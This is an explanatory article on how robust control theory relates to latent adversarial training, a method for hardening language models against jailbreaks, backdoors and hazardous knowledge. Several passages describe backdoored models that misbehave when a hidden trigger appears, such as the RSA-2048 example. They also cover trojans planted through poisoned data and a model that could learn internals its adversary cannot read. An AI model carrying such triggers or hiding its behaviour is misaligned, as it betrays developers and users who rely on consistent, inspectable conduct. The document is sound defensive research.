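# Robust control theory and latent adversarial training of language models

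## What do robust control and latent adversarial training try to do?

Robust control is the branch of engineering that designs feedback systems to keep working under every disturbance or modelling error in a stated set. Latent adversarial training (LAT) is a much newer method for fine-tuning neural networks, including language models. An optimiser alters the values a network computes internally to make it misbehave, and the network is trained to behave well despite those changes. In both cases, the designer specifies a set of perturbations and judges the system by its performance under the worst of them, whereas ordinary design judges it by average performance. Engineers using robust control can prove how a system will perform in the worst case if they know its equations, while the evidence for LAT is experimental. It is unclear how much of the mathematics of robust control applies to LAT,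 and hardly anyone has studied the question directly.

### Feedback and the worst case

Cruise control in a car is a feedback loop. The car is the system being controlled, which engineers call the plant. The speedometer measures the car's speed, and the controller is the rule that turns that measurement into a throttle setting. A hill or a headwind is a disturbance, which is an unwanted input that the designer does not choose. When a hill slows the car, the speed reading drops and the controller opens the throttle, which restores the speed without any map of the hills.

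The same loop can make errors in speed worse. A controller that reacts strongly to a small error holds the car close to its target speed, but an engine takes time to respond. If the controller keeps acting on an old reading, the car overshoots, the controller overcorrects, and the swings can grow. A setting that works for an engine with a half-second delay may cause growing swings in a worn engine that takes a full second. The cause in that case is a small error in the designer's equations, not a change outside the car.

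Engineers knew this trade-off early. Harold Black invented the negative-feedback amplifier in 1927, and Hendrik Bode and Harry Nyquist then worked out how much feedback a circuit could take before it became unstable. In the state-space methods of the 1960s and 1970s, the designer instead wrote equations for the plant, assumed a statistical description of the noise, and computed the controller with the lowest expected cost. The best-known version, linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, is optimal on average if the equations and statistics are right. It did not explicitly allow for errors in them, and the resulting designs often tolerated little error. Robust control grew out of criticism of these methods by students of the older school, starting in the late 1970s.

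The new approach made model error part of the specification. The designer states an uncertainty set, for example every engine delay between 0.3 and 1.2 seconds, and looks for a single controller that works for the whole set. George Zames's framework from around 1980 led to H-infinity control, which minimises the largest amplification from disturbance energy to error energy. The bound on that amplification is called the attenuation level, written $\gamma$. With a smaller $\gamma$, the same gust of wind can cause less error in speed. The guarantees are theorems about a mathematical plant and a stated set, so they cover a real car only if its behaviour falls inside that set. A wide set forces a cautious controller, and critics within the field have long complained that worst-case designs are too conservative.

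### Perturbing a model from the inside

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. Nearly all current models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector and pass the vectors through a series of layers. At each token position, every layer computes a result from the current vector and information from earlier positions, then adds that result to the vector. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. In Llama 2 7B, a model with seven billion weights that Meta released in 2023 and that appears in much of the LAT literature, the vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers. The model's activations, which are the numbers it computes for a particular prompt, change with each prompt, while its weights stay fixed.

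Developers fine-tune such models to refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Jailbreaks are prompts that get past the refusal. The usual repair is adversarial training: find inputs on which the model fails, then train it to behave well on them. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, write the standard objective as

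$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|_p \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i)),\, y_i\big).$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th training input and $y_i$ is the output the developer wants. The network, with weights $\theta$, splits into an early part $f_\theta$, which turns the input into activations, and a later part $g_\theta$, which turns those activations into an output. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is large when the output is far from $y_i$. The perturbation $\delta_i$ is the attacker's change to the input. Its length, measured by the norm $\|\cdot\|_p$, is at most the perturbation budget $\epsilon$.

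For images this works directly, since one can add a small number to a pixel. One cannot add a small number to a word. Attackers of language models therefore search through discrete tokens, which takes a great deal of computation, or they perturb the vectors that stand for the tokens at the bottom of the network. LAT moves the perturbation further in, after $f_\theta$:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|_p \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\, y_i\big).$$

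This is untargeted LAT. The attacker pushes the model away from the good output and does not care where it ends up. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, introduced a targeted form for language models, in which the attacker pushes toward a particular bad output $\tilde y_i$, such as compliance with a harmful request:

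$$\delta_i^{*} = \arg\min_{\|\delta_i\|_2 \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\, \tilde y_i\big), \qquad \min_\theta \sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i^{*}),\, y_i\big).$$

The first expression is the inner problem, the attacker's search. The second is the outer problem, the update of the model. In practice the two alternate:

1. Run the prompt through the early layers and record the activations $f_\theta(x_i)$.
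2. Add a perturbation, run the remaining layers, and compute how the attacker's loss would change with each entry of $\delta_i$. Move $\delta_i$ a small step in the direction that helps the attacker. If its length now exceeds $\epsilon$, shrink it back to the limit. Repeat several times. This procedure is projected gradient descent.
3. Freeze $\delta_i$ and update the weights so that the model gives the good output despite it.
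4. Train on harmless conversations without any perturbation, or penalise drift from the original model on them, so that the model does not lose its general abilities.

*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses LAT as a baseline and gives a concrete recipe for it. In each cycle, the attacker takes 16 steps within a budget of 6.0, then the model takes 4 update steps, which change only a small set of added weights called adapters. The cycle repeats 500 times. The paper also combines both aims into a single quantity, the loss on the good output minus the loss on the bad one, which the attacker raises and the model lowers. In the basic targeted version above, the attacker and model optimise different losses, which matters for any comparison with the two-player games of control theory.

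Sheshadri and colleagues perturb only the prompt positions, because the attacker and the model train on different answers to the same prompt. To train refusal, they use triples of a harmful request, a harmful reply and a refusal. The main practical difference between targeted and untargeted LAT is that the targeted form needs such triples. A developer who can write down the bad reply can aim the attack at it. Without one, an untargeted attacker may use its perturbation budget to turn a refusal into gibberish, which raises the loss just as compliance does. In Sheshadri and colleagues' own comparison, untargeted LAT roughly matched targeted LAT against some jailbreaks and did much worse against others. But developers cannot write a bad reply $\tilde y_i$ for a failure nobody has imagined, so they cannot aim targeted LAT at it.

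Step 2 also differs from control theory. The objective is defined by the worst perturbation in the set, but gradient descent returns only the worst one it finds. No theorem guarantees that the two are the same, so a model that withstands the perturbation it was tested on could still fail under another in the set.

### From worst-case guarantees to latent attacks

Concern about rare failures motivated LAT. By 2019 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had argued that good average behaviour on the training data is too weak a guarantee for a powerful system, since one failure in a new situation could do irreversible damage. Adversarial training only partly addresses this, because the world will probably produce failures that developers missed, however long they search. One of Christiano's remedies was to let the adversary directly control some of the model's internal computation. He added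 that the adversary needs enough freedom to produce any failure that could arise naturally, but not so much that it can break any model, a condition that LAT researchers still struggle to meet.

Evan Hubinger, who worked on the problem at OpenAI with Christiano as his mentor, developed it further in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. Its central example, which Hubinger credits to Christiano, is a model that behaves well until its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published number that nobody has factored. An adversary who must supply an actual input cannot expose this model without first factoring the number, but somebody may publish the factors after deployment, and the model would then misbehave. A more ordinary trigger, such as a date later than any in the training data, would also work.

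Christiano proposed relaxing the adversary's task by letting it describe an input instead of producing one. An example of such a description, or "pseudo-input", is "an input that contains a factorisation of RSA-2048". For this to work, the adversary should easily find a pseudo-input that makes the model behave unacceptably if one exists, and a good model should still be able to behave acceptably on all pseudo-inputs. Hubinger preferred to weight each description by how likely it is to come true in deployment, so that absurd ones would count for little. LAT instead gives full weight to every perturbation shorter than $\epsilon$, however unlikely the model is ever to compute the resulting activations, which is closer to how a robust control engineer treats an uncertainty set.

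In 2022 Adam Jermyn turned the relaxation into a training loop in the post *Latent Adversarial Training*. An adversary called the Surgeon edits the activations of a model called the Agent, and training then updates the Agent while treating the edits as constants. For the RSA-2048 model, the Surgeon would only have to find where the network registers "factors present" and switch it on, without factoring anything. Jermyn wanted limits on the size, number and location of the edits, because a Surgeon that can rewrite the last layer can make any model output any word.

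Readers of the post raised two objections that no one has fully answered. First, if the switch is a single activation that jumps from very small to very large, a Surgeon limited to small edits cannot flip it directly, and finding the right combination of small upstream edits might be as hard as factoring the number. Second, the training pressure could just as easily favour internals that the Surgeon cannot read as internals that are safe. Jermyn accepted that this could happen and hoped for real robustness. Jermyn also thought that LAT would come too late for a model that had already learned robust deception, so it would have to be used from the start of training. The language-model experiments described here all start from finished models.

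Sankaranarayanan and colleagues trained image classifiers on latent perturbations in 2018, mainly to make them withstand small pixel changes with less computation. In 2024, Casper and colleagues used the technique to defend against kinds of attack not covered in training. They fine-tuned models on poisoned data to plant trojans, hidden triggers that set off a wrong output. They then fine-tuned the models again on clean data with random perturbations of the activations, ordinary adversarial training, or untargeted LAT, and tested them on clean data, the planted triggers, and new kinds of attack. LAT usually gave a better combination of clean performance and robustness, at least when applied to the layer that suited it best. Sheshadri and colleagues later trained models against targeted latent attacks to resist jailbreaks and to remove both backdoors with unknown triggers and hazardous knowledge.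 They argued that fine-tuning tends to suppress harmful capabilities without removing them, so attacks on a model's internal activations can still bring them out.

### What the perturbation stands for

Casper and colleagues use LAT because they want models that cope with differences between development and deployment that nobody can specify beforehand, such as trojans, jailbreaks, new attacks and rare events. Latent perturbations stand in for all of these during training, and resistance to the perturbations themselves is not the final aim. The threat they consider is "not an attacker that has access to the latent space", meaning someone who can change a running model's activations.

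They expect the stand-in to work because many different prompts that trigger the same failure may produce similar activations. The space of possible prompts is enormous, but deeper in the network the model represents its input in a more compressed and abstract form. If their hypothesis is right, an attacker who manipulates the activations there can reach the failure without knowing any of the prompts. Some of the resulting activations will correspond to no possible prompt. Casper and colleagues consider this useful, because the attack can then cover failures that a search over inputs would miss.

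One part of the argument can be proved. Suppose that a model gives the good output for every perturbation of length at most $\epsilon$ around the activations of a prompt $x$. Then it also gives the good output on any other prompt $x'$ with the same number of tokens for which $\|f_\theta(x')-f_\theta(x)\| \le \epsilon$, because the difference between the two sets of activations is itself one of the permitted perturbations. The rest is empirical. It depends on whether real jailbreaks lie that close to a prompt the model already refuses, and whether training makes the model robust to every perturbation within that limit. There is a little evidence about distance from a milder problem, sensitivity to phrasing. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025), which uses LAT to reduce this sensitivity, measured the distance between the embeddings of paraphrases of the same query. The paraphrase on which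 the model did worst was generally further from the original than paraphrases typically are from one another. If jailbreaks follow the same pattern, an $\epsilon$ fitted to typical variation will be too small to cover them.

A control engineer chooses an uncertainty set that they believe contains the true plant, so a proof that covers the whole set also covers the plant. In LAT, the set is a tool for training the model. Even a proof that no perturbation in the ball of radius $\epsilon$ causes failure would not show how the model responds to a jailbreak whose activations lie outside the ball, so the published evaluations measure such attacks.

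### Calls for control theory in alignment

Several researchers have argued that alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, needs more control theory. In *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) argues that much alignment research consists of observations about particular models and lacks the formal tools that would let its results generalise. Perrier proposes a stack of ten layers, from hardware to social institutions, with control methods for each. Perrier lists H-infinity control among the tools for keeping performance acceptable under bounded uncertainty.

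The worked example in that paper shows how much such a programme has to assume. It models training as a linear process with random noise, and a safety score as a linear function of the weights plus more noise:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - u_t + \xi_t, \qquad y_t = c^{\top} w_t + v_t,$$

where $w_t$ is the vector of weights at step $t$, $u_t$ the update, $y_t$ the safety score, $c$ a known vector, and $\xi_t$ and $v_t$ are noise. Textbook methods can regulate a system of this form. Nobody has shown that the toxicity of a chatbot's answers depends on billions of weights in anything like this way, and Perrier presents the model as a toy. It also belongs to the linear-quadratic family, the tradition whose neglect of modelling error provoked robust control in the first place. Perrier in fact recommends stochastic control most strongly, on the ground that bounds which hold on average or with high probability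 may suit language models better than absolute ones.

Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026), in *When control meets large language models*, survey both the use of language models to tune industrial controllers and the use of control concepts to steer language models through their prompts, weights or activations. They call control theory essential for understanding, regulating and safely deploying these models. Much of their case rests on similarities between the two fields, which both steer trajectories, use feedback and are concerned with stability under perturbation. They describe training from human feedback as a control loop, with the model as the system, human judgements as the signal and the learning algorithm as the controller. This is an apt analogy, but it does not provide a stability theorem for the training process.

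Neither call derives LAT from robust control, and no such derivation appears to exist in print. Casper and colleagues obtain their objective by moving the perturbation in the standard adversarial training formula from the input to the activations. *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing* (Casper, 2024) cites a different engineering precedent, the factor of safety. Builders may design a structure to carry five times its greatest expected load, and one can likewise test a model under stresses stronger than it should meet in use. This rule about margins is looser than H-infinity control, which specifies a set of disturbances and proves a bound that holds for all of them. The connection between the two fields therefore has to rest on the mathematics they share.

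### The size of the experiments

All the published evidence comes from small models. Casper and colleagues tested an image classifier (ResNet-50), a text classifier (DeBERTa-v3-large) and Llama 2 7B. Sheshadri and colleagues added Llama 3 8B, and each of their LAT runs fitted on a single GPU and took less than 12 hours. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) used Llama 2 7B to study how LAT changes the internal encoding of refusal. More recent work has changed the application more than the model size. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) used targeted LAT to train models to disagree with statements that express undesirable traits, while the attacker pushed them to agree. The largest model so far seems to be gemma-2-9b, which has about nine billion weights. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*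 (2026) trained it, Ministral-8B and OLMo-2-7B not to leak information.

No one appears to have published a test on a model with 30 billion or more weights. In 2022, Jermyn made the still untested guess that researchers could use small models to work out the right limits on the adversary, and that the problem would not change much with scale, but added that this intuition could be wrong.

Funders and laboratories have shown interest in LAT. In 2025, Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* listed it among the alternatives to adversarial training that the funder wanted to support. Ethan Perez, a co-author of the Sheshadri paper, worked at Anthropic. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites Casper and colleagues and suggests that developers may want to train against synthetic internal activations, but it does not report any use of the method.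 No leading laboratory seems to have said publicly that it used LAT on a released model, although laboratories do not disclose everything about their training.

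## Are the two the same mathematical problem?

For linear systems, the two are very nearly the same problem. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation*, took the adversarial training objective from machine learning and posed it for a linear plant with quadratic costs. They proved that if the controller can measure the plant's full state, the best design is an H-infinity controller at some attenuation level $\gamma$, which depends on the adversary's budget and the background noise. With partial measurements the match is looser, because the best controller differs from the standard H-infinity one. Lee and colleagues know of no numerical method that provably finds it. A transformer is not a linear system, so one has to check each step of the argument again for a network.

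### The H-infinity game

A linear plant has a state $x_t$, a list of numbers that determines, together with future inputs, how the plant will behave. For a car on cruise control, it might hold the error in speed and the throttle position. At each time step the controller chooses an input $u_t$, a disturbance $w_t$ arrives, and the state becomes

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+Dw_t,$$

where the matrices $A$, $B$ and $D$ describe the plant. In the H-infinity game, a designer chooses the rule for $u$ and an adversary chooses $w$:

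$$\min_{u}\max_{w}\;\sum_t\Big(x_t^\top Qx_t+u_t^\top Ru_t-\gamma^2\|w_t\|^2\Big).$$

The first term measures error and the second measures control effort, with weights $Q$ and $R$ that the designer sets. The third penalizes the adversary by $\gamma^2$ for each unit of disturbance energy.

Suppose the plant starts at $x_0=0$ and the designer's rule keeps this total at or below zero for every disturbance. Moving the last term to the other side gives

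$$\sum_t\big(x_t^\top Qx_t+u_t^\top Ru_t\big)\;\le\;\gamma^2\sum_t\|w_t\|^2.$$

Error energy, counting control effort, then never exceeds $\gamma^2$ times the disturbance energy. This is the guarantee that H-infinity control offers.

Engineers first wrote H-infinity control in terms of how a system responds to each frequency, which made controllers hard to compute. As *Disturbance Attenuation for Linear Systems Optimal Solutions and Nonlinear Control* recounts, Glover and Doyle found solutions in the time domain, and Tamer Başar then connected them to older work on games. He used dynamic programming, which solves a multi-step problem backwards from its last step, and set out the method with Pierre Bernhard in the book *H∞-Optimal Control and Related Minimax Design Problems*. According to *hinf optimal control dynamic games* (2018), Başar and Bernhard start from a disturbance with a fixed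 limit on its total energy, but first solve a game that replaces the limit with a penalty on that energy.

In H-infinity control, the designer moves first and the adversary responds to a known rule. LAT has the same order, because the attacker works on a model whose weights are already set. The H-infinity game is also zero-sum, meaning that one player minimizes the same quantity the other maximizes. Untargeted LAT is zero-sum too, as is the version in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, which uses a single combined loss. Basic targeted LAT is not zero-sum, so some perturbation within the budget may harm the good reply more than the one its attacker looks for. Even if the attacker searches perfectly, the loss the model trains on is therefore not an upper bound over all perturbations within the budget.

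### A one-step example

Let the state be one number $x$, such as a car's speed error. The controller makes one correction $u$, and then the adversary adds $w$:

$$\min_u\max_w\;(x+u+w)^2+u^2-\gamma^2w^2.$$

Take the adversary's problem first, with $u$ fixed. The terms that involve $w$ expand to

$$(x+u)^2+2(x+u)w-(\gamma^2-1)w^2.$$

If $\gamma^2<1$, the last term grows with $w$ and the adversary can make the cost as large as it likes. The same happens at $\gamma^2=1$ unless $u$ cancels $x$ exactly. Only when $\gamma^2>1$ does the curve bend downward and have a peak for every $u$, and setting its derivative to zero locates that peak at

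$$w^*=\frac{x+u}{\gamma^2-1}.$$

Putting $w^*$ back leaves the controller to minimise $c\,(x+u)^2+u^2$, where $c=\gamma^2/(\gamma^2-1)$. The adversary has in effect raised the weight on the leftover error from 1 to $c$. Setting the derivative with respect to $u$ to zero gives

$$u^*=-\frac{c\,x}{c+1}.$$

| $\gamma^2$ | $c$ | Correction $u^*$ | Worst disturbance $w^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| infinite | 1 | $-x/2$ | $0$ |
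| 2 | 2 | $-2x/3$ | $x/3$ |
| 1.1 | 11 | $-11x/12$ | $5x/6$ |

With an infinite penalty on the disturbance, the adversary does nothing, and the controller is the ordinary optimal one, which removes half the error because removing more would take too much effort. As the penalty falls toward 1, the controller cancels almost the whole error, and it makes that effort even when no disturbance comes. Below 1, no controller works, because the disturbance arrives after the correction and enters the final error whatever the controller did.

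Lee and colleagues' general condition means the same thing. It requires $D^\top PD$ to be smaller than $\gamma^2I$, where the matrix $P$ measures the total future penalty from a given state. In the example, $D$ and $P$ both equal 1, which gives $\gamma^2>1$.

The breakdown value also depends on what the controller can measure. If it could measure $w$ before acting, it would choose $u=-(x+w)/2$. The adversary would then maximize $(x+w)^2/2-\gamma^2w^2$, which has a peak whenever $\gamma^2>1/2$. When $\gamma^2>1$, the final cost is $\gamma^2x^2/(2\gamma^2-1)$ regardless of who moves first. When $\gamma^2$ is between 1/2 and 1, the cost stays bounded only if the controller measures the disturbance before acting.

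### From a price to a budget

LAT does not penalise the attacker for perturbations up to the budget $\epsilon$ and forbids larger ones. In the one-step example, the worst disturbance of size at most $\epsilon$ pushes the leftover error further from zero, so the controller minimises $(|x+u|+\epsilon)^2+u^2$. For positive $x$ and $\epsilon\le x$, the minimum is at $u=-(x+\epsilon)/2$. A budget of $x/3$ gives $u=-2x/3$, and a budget of $5x/6$ gives $u=-11x/12$, as in the table. Each penalty level $\gamma$ has a matching budget $\epsilon=x/(2\gamma^2-1)$, which is the size of the disturbance that the adversary chooses under that penalty.

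But the match between $\gamma$ and $\epsilon$ depends on $x$. With a fixed $\gamma$, the penalty lets the disturbance grow in proportion to the error, while a fixed $\epsilon$ limits the disturbance to the same size for every starting point. A developer who uses one $\epsilon$ for all prompts is therefore in effect using a $\gamma$ that varies between prompts.

The budget form also has no breakdown point, since its cost is finite for every $\epsilon$. When $\epsilon$ reaches $x$, the corresponding penalty coefficient has fallen to 1 and the controller cancels the whole error. Raising $\epsilon$ further only increases the cost. A developer who sets $\epsilon$ too high therefore sees only a higher loss, which could have other causes, whereas an engineer who sets $\gamma$ too low learns that no solution exists.

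For linear systems, Lee and colleagues search for the $\gamma$ that matches a given energy budget. They guess a $\gamma$, compute the best controller, and work out how much energy the worst adversary uses on average. If it uses less than the budget, they lower $\gamma$, which reduces the penalty on energy; if it uses more, they raise $\gamma$. Each repetition halves the range of possible values. Their objective takes the worst disturbance for each draw of random noise and averages over the draws, while pure H-infinity control does not average. LAT has the same mixed form, with prompts in place of noise, so a model can score well on the LAT objective while failing badly on a few prompts.

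The abstract of *A game theoretic approach to the optimal control of uncertain systems*, which studies plants with uncertain parameters, states that the version with a penalty instead of a fixed limit solves the original problem if the worst perturbation lies on the boundary of the permitted set. The example satisfies this condition because a larger $w$ in the right direction always does more damage. A network might not, since its most harmful perturbation may lie inside the boundary.

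Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, proved a version for machine learning that does not need linearity. They put the budget on the average cost of the changes across a dataset, so the attacker may spend heavily on one example and nothing on another. The worst loss within a budget $\rho$ then equals

$$\inf_{\gamma\ge0}\Big\{\gamma\rho+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{z}\big(\ell(z)-\gamma\,c(z,z_0)\big)\Big]\Big\},$$

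where $z_0$ is an original example, $z$ its altered version, $\ell$ the loss and $c(z,z_0)$ the cost of the change, typically a squared distance. Their $\gamma$ does the job of $\gamma^2$ in the control game. LAT limits each example separately, so this equation does not apply to it as it stands.

The analysis by Sinha and colleagues has a counterpart to the breakdown value. If the penalty curves the attacker's objective downward more than the loss can curve it upward, the objective has a single peak, which gradient ascent will find. In the one-step example, the loss has curvature 2 and the penalty has curvature $2\gamma^2$, so the condition is again $\gamma^2>1$. Sinha and colleagues say that this covers only small to moderate amounts of robustness. With a lower penalty, the search may miss the worst case. They prove that finding it is NP-hard for networks with ReLU activations, which have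 a kink at zero, so no efficient general method is likely to exist. The proof does not cover the smooth activations used in Llama models, but no published LAT experiment appears to have measured the curvature needed to check whether gradient ascent will find the worst case.

One method related to LAT does use a Lagrange multiplier. In *Same Question, Different Words*, the inner loop searches for the largest perturbation that changes the model's loss by no more than a set amount, on the assumption that a paraphrase should leave the loss roughly unchanged. Projection cannot enforce this limit, so the method penalizes violations with a Lagrange multiplier, which it raises whenever the perturbation changes the loss too much. The method improved the win rate on the worst paraphrase by 0.5 to 4 percentage points over ordinary fine-tuning.

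### Layers as time steps

A control game runs over time, and a transformer processes a prompt in layers. To compare them, let each layer be one time step. If $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$ at all token positions, then

$$h_{\ell+1}=h_\ell+F_\ell(h_\ell;\theta_\ell)+\delta_\ell,$$

where $F_\ell$ is what the next layer adds, $\theta_\ell$ are its weights, and $\delta_\ell$ is the attacker's perturbation, which is zero at layers the attacker leaves alone. This only relabels the computation and assumes nothing about the model. Liu, Chen and Theodorou (2025), in *Optimal Control Theoretic Neural Optimizer*, use the same reading for training in general, with activations as the state and weights as the control inputs. They prove that backpropagation, the standard method for computing how the loss changes with each weight, amounts to dynamic programming with only first-order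 terms kept.

In *Controllable AI*, Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026) describe depth as a time-varying system with a finite horizon, because each layer has its own weights and the system ends after the last layer. They add three other directions in which a model evolves: information moves between token positions inside a layer, the whole stack runs again for each new token, and each finished reply changes what the user or the outside world sends back. LAT applies its perturbation along depth, but the harm appears in the generated text. Because later positions read from earlier ones, a perturbation on the prompt can affect every word of the reply.

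In their jailbreak experiments on Llama 2, Sheshadri and colleagues attacked layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 together, with a separate limit at each. This resembles a disturbance signal more than a single perturbation does, but H-infinity control counts total energy instead of limiting each layer separately. Four perturbations of size $\epsilon$ have a total energy of $4\epsilon^2$, which an adversary could instead spend on one perturbation of size $2\epsilon$ at a single layer. A model that withstands every signal of energy $4\epsilon^2$ would therefore also withstand the LAT attacker, but the reverse does not hold.

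### Adversarial training as a differential game

The closest published link between the two kinds of game concerns image classifiers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *You Only Propagate Once*, wrote adversarial training as a discrete-time differential game, in which two players influence one evolving system. Leaving out an optional penalty on the weights, the game is

$$\min_\theta\max_{\|\eta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ell_i(x_{i,T}),\qquad x_{i,1}=f_0(x_{i,0}+\eta_i,\theta_0),\quad x_{i,t+1}=f_t(x_{i,t},\theta_t).$$

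Image $i$ enters as $x_{i,0}$ and passes through $T$ layers. One player chooses the weights of every layer, and the other chooses a perturbation $\eta_i$ that may change each pixel by at most $\epsilon$.

Pontryagin's maximum principle gives conditions that a solution of such a problem must meet. It pairs each state with a costate $p_t$. For a network, this is the gradient of the final loss with respect to the state at layer $t$, as computed by backpropagation, with its sign reversed. The principle defines a score for each layer, the Hamiltonian $H_t=p_{t+1}\cdot f_t(x_t,\theta_t)$. At a solution, with states and costates held fixed, each layer's weights maximise the sum of its scores over the examples, while the perturbation minimises the score of the first layer. A network can meet these conditions and still be a poor solution. The proof assumes twice-differentiable layers, which excludes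 ReLU.

Given the costate, the perturbation interacts only with the first layer. Zhang and colleagues use this to speed up training. They run one full pass through the network, freeze the costate, and update the perturbation $n$ times using the first layer alone. They repeat this $m$ times before changing the weights. On the CIFAR10 image set, training a large network with ten full attack steps per update took 2,713 minutes, and the network correctly classified 47.04% of attacked images and 87.30% of clean ones. With $m=5$ and $n=3$, training took 476 minutes, and accuracy was 47.98% on attacked images and 86.70% on clean ones.

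The same shortcut should work for LAT, with the layer just after the perturbation replacing the first layer. No published LAT experiment appears to have used it.

Seidman, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Learning as Optimal Control*, supplied the first convergence proof for this algorithm. They point out that changing the input amounts to disturbing the initial state of a control system, which is a special case of the H-infinity problem. Their theorem needs the following:

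- The layers, the loss and their gradients change at a limited rate, which again rules out ReLU.
- Within the permitted set, the loss is strongly concave in the perturbation: it curves downward everywhere, by at least a fixed amount $\mu$.
- Computing gradients on small batches of data adds noise with variance at most $\sigma^2$.

Write $\mathcal{R}(\theta)$ for the average worst-case loss. After $N$ weight updates,

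$$\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^N\mathbb{E}\|\nabla\mathcal{R}(\theta^k)\|^2\le4\sigma\sqrt{\frac{L\Delta}{N}}+\frac{5L_{\theta\eta}^2}{\mu}\left[a\Big(1-\frac{\mu}{L_{\eta\eta}}\Big)^{mn+1}+b\,(n-1)^2\right].$$

Here $\Delta$ is the gap between the starting value of $\mathcal{R}$ and its lowest possible value, and $L$, $L_{\theta\eta}$ and $L_{\eta\eta}$ bound how fast various gradients change. The constants $a$ and $b$ do not depend on $m$ or $n$. The first term shrinks as training goes on but the bracket does not, so the theorem guarantees only that training comes near a point where the slope of $\mathcal{R}$ is small, which need not be the best model. Within the bracket, the first part falls with more attack steps, and the second grows when the attacker reuses an old gradient too often. In the paper's experiment on handwritten digits, robust accuracy did drop quickly once $n$ passed a certain point.

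LAT normally recomputes the full gradient at every step, which corresponds to $n=1$ and removes the last term. With 16 attack steps and $L_{\eta\eta}$ ten times as large as $\mu$, the remaining factor would be $0.9^{17}$, or about 0.17.

Strong concavity is the hardest assumption to accept for LAT. Even the one-step example violates it, because $(x+u+w)^2$ is convex in $w$ and becomes concave only after subtracting a penalty $\gamma^2 w^2$ with $\gamma^2>1$. Seidman and colleagues defend the assumption by citing the penalty formulation of Sinha and colleagues. LAT limits the size of the perturbation but does not penalize it, so nothing in its objective makes the loss concave, and the theorem does not show that LAT converges.

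### Where the match fails

| Robust control | Latent adversarial training | Quality of the match |
|---|---|---|
| State at time $t$ | Activations after layer $\ell$ | Exact, by relabelling |
| Costate | Gradient from backpropagation | Exact up to sign, for smooth layers |
| Price $\gamma^2$ on disturbance energy | Perturbation budget $\epsilon$ | Theorem for linear systems; conditional for networks |
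| Fixed plant, chosen controller | Weights that do both jobs | Partial at best |
| Adversary that reacts over time | One fixed perturbation per example | Same only without randomness |
| Formula for the worst disturbance | Gradient search | Fails, because the network is nonlinear |
| Stability over unlimited time | Limited amplification over the remaining layers | Substitute |
| Error energy | Meaning of the reply | Analogy |

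A control designer adds a controller to a plant that physics has fixed, whereas training a transformer changes the same weights that carry the perturbation forward. This weakens any argument from the limits of control. In the one-step example, $\gamma^2$ cannot go below 1 because the disturbance enters at full strength. If it entered as $bw$, the limit would be $b^2$, and a designer free to change $b$ could make that limit as small as they liked. Training has some of this freedom. Transformer layers usually rescale the residual stream before using it, so a model that learned to produce larger activations would reduce the effect of a fixed $\epsilon$ without becoming any safer against real prompts.

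Adapters partly restore the division between plant and controller. In the recipe from *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, each adapter sits beside a frozen attention or feed-forward matrix and adds a linear function of that matrix's input, much as a linear controller responds to a measured state. The frozen model can then be treated as the plant, although the adapters are inside its layers and change its behavior throughout.

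The adversary in the control game can respond to each new state, whereas LAT computes one perturbation for each example and holds it fixed. *(Robust) Control Theory Fundamentals* (Parrilo, 2019) classes robust optimisation as a static game and robust control as a dynamic one, which places LAT with robust optimisation. When the weights are fixed and nothing is random, the attacker can do just as well by planning ahead, because it can predict every later activation. The difference matters when there is randomness. Lee and colleagues let the adversary base its choices only on noise that has already occurred. A LAT attacker works against a reply written in advance, but a deployed model usually samples its words at random, and a person attacking it can read each answer before writing the next prompt. The model's weights stay the same during a conversation, so later layers may undo some of the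 damage, but only in ways that training has already built in, unlike a feedback controller that steers the activations as the model runs.

Language models are nonlinear, so the exact formulas of linear control theory do not apply to them. In a linear system, doubling the disturbance doubles its effect, so a single $\gamma$ applies to disturbances of every size, and Lee and colleagues can write down the worst one exactly. A language model may keep refusing under perturbations up to some size and comply beyond it. One can apply H-infinity theory to a linear approximation of the model around a given prompt, but the result holds only for perturbations small enough for the approximation to stay accurate. The nonlinear problem also has no guaranteed saddle point, at which it would not matter whether the attacker or the model moves first. This is one reason why training the two in turn can fail.

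Stability normally concerns a system's behavior over infinite time, but a forward pass stops after perhaps 32 layers. Under a definition based on endless growth, every such model would therefore be stable. A useful substitute is the maximum factor by which the remaining layers can amplify a perturbation. The proof by Seidman and colleagues contains a simple bound: if each layer stretches the distance between two states by at most a factor $K$, then $t$ layers stretch it by at most $K^t$. With $K=1.2$, the 24 layers after layer 8 of a 32-layer model could enlarge a perturbation up to about 79 times. The true figure may be far lower, since one layer may shrink a direction that the previous layer stretched.

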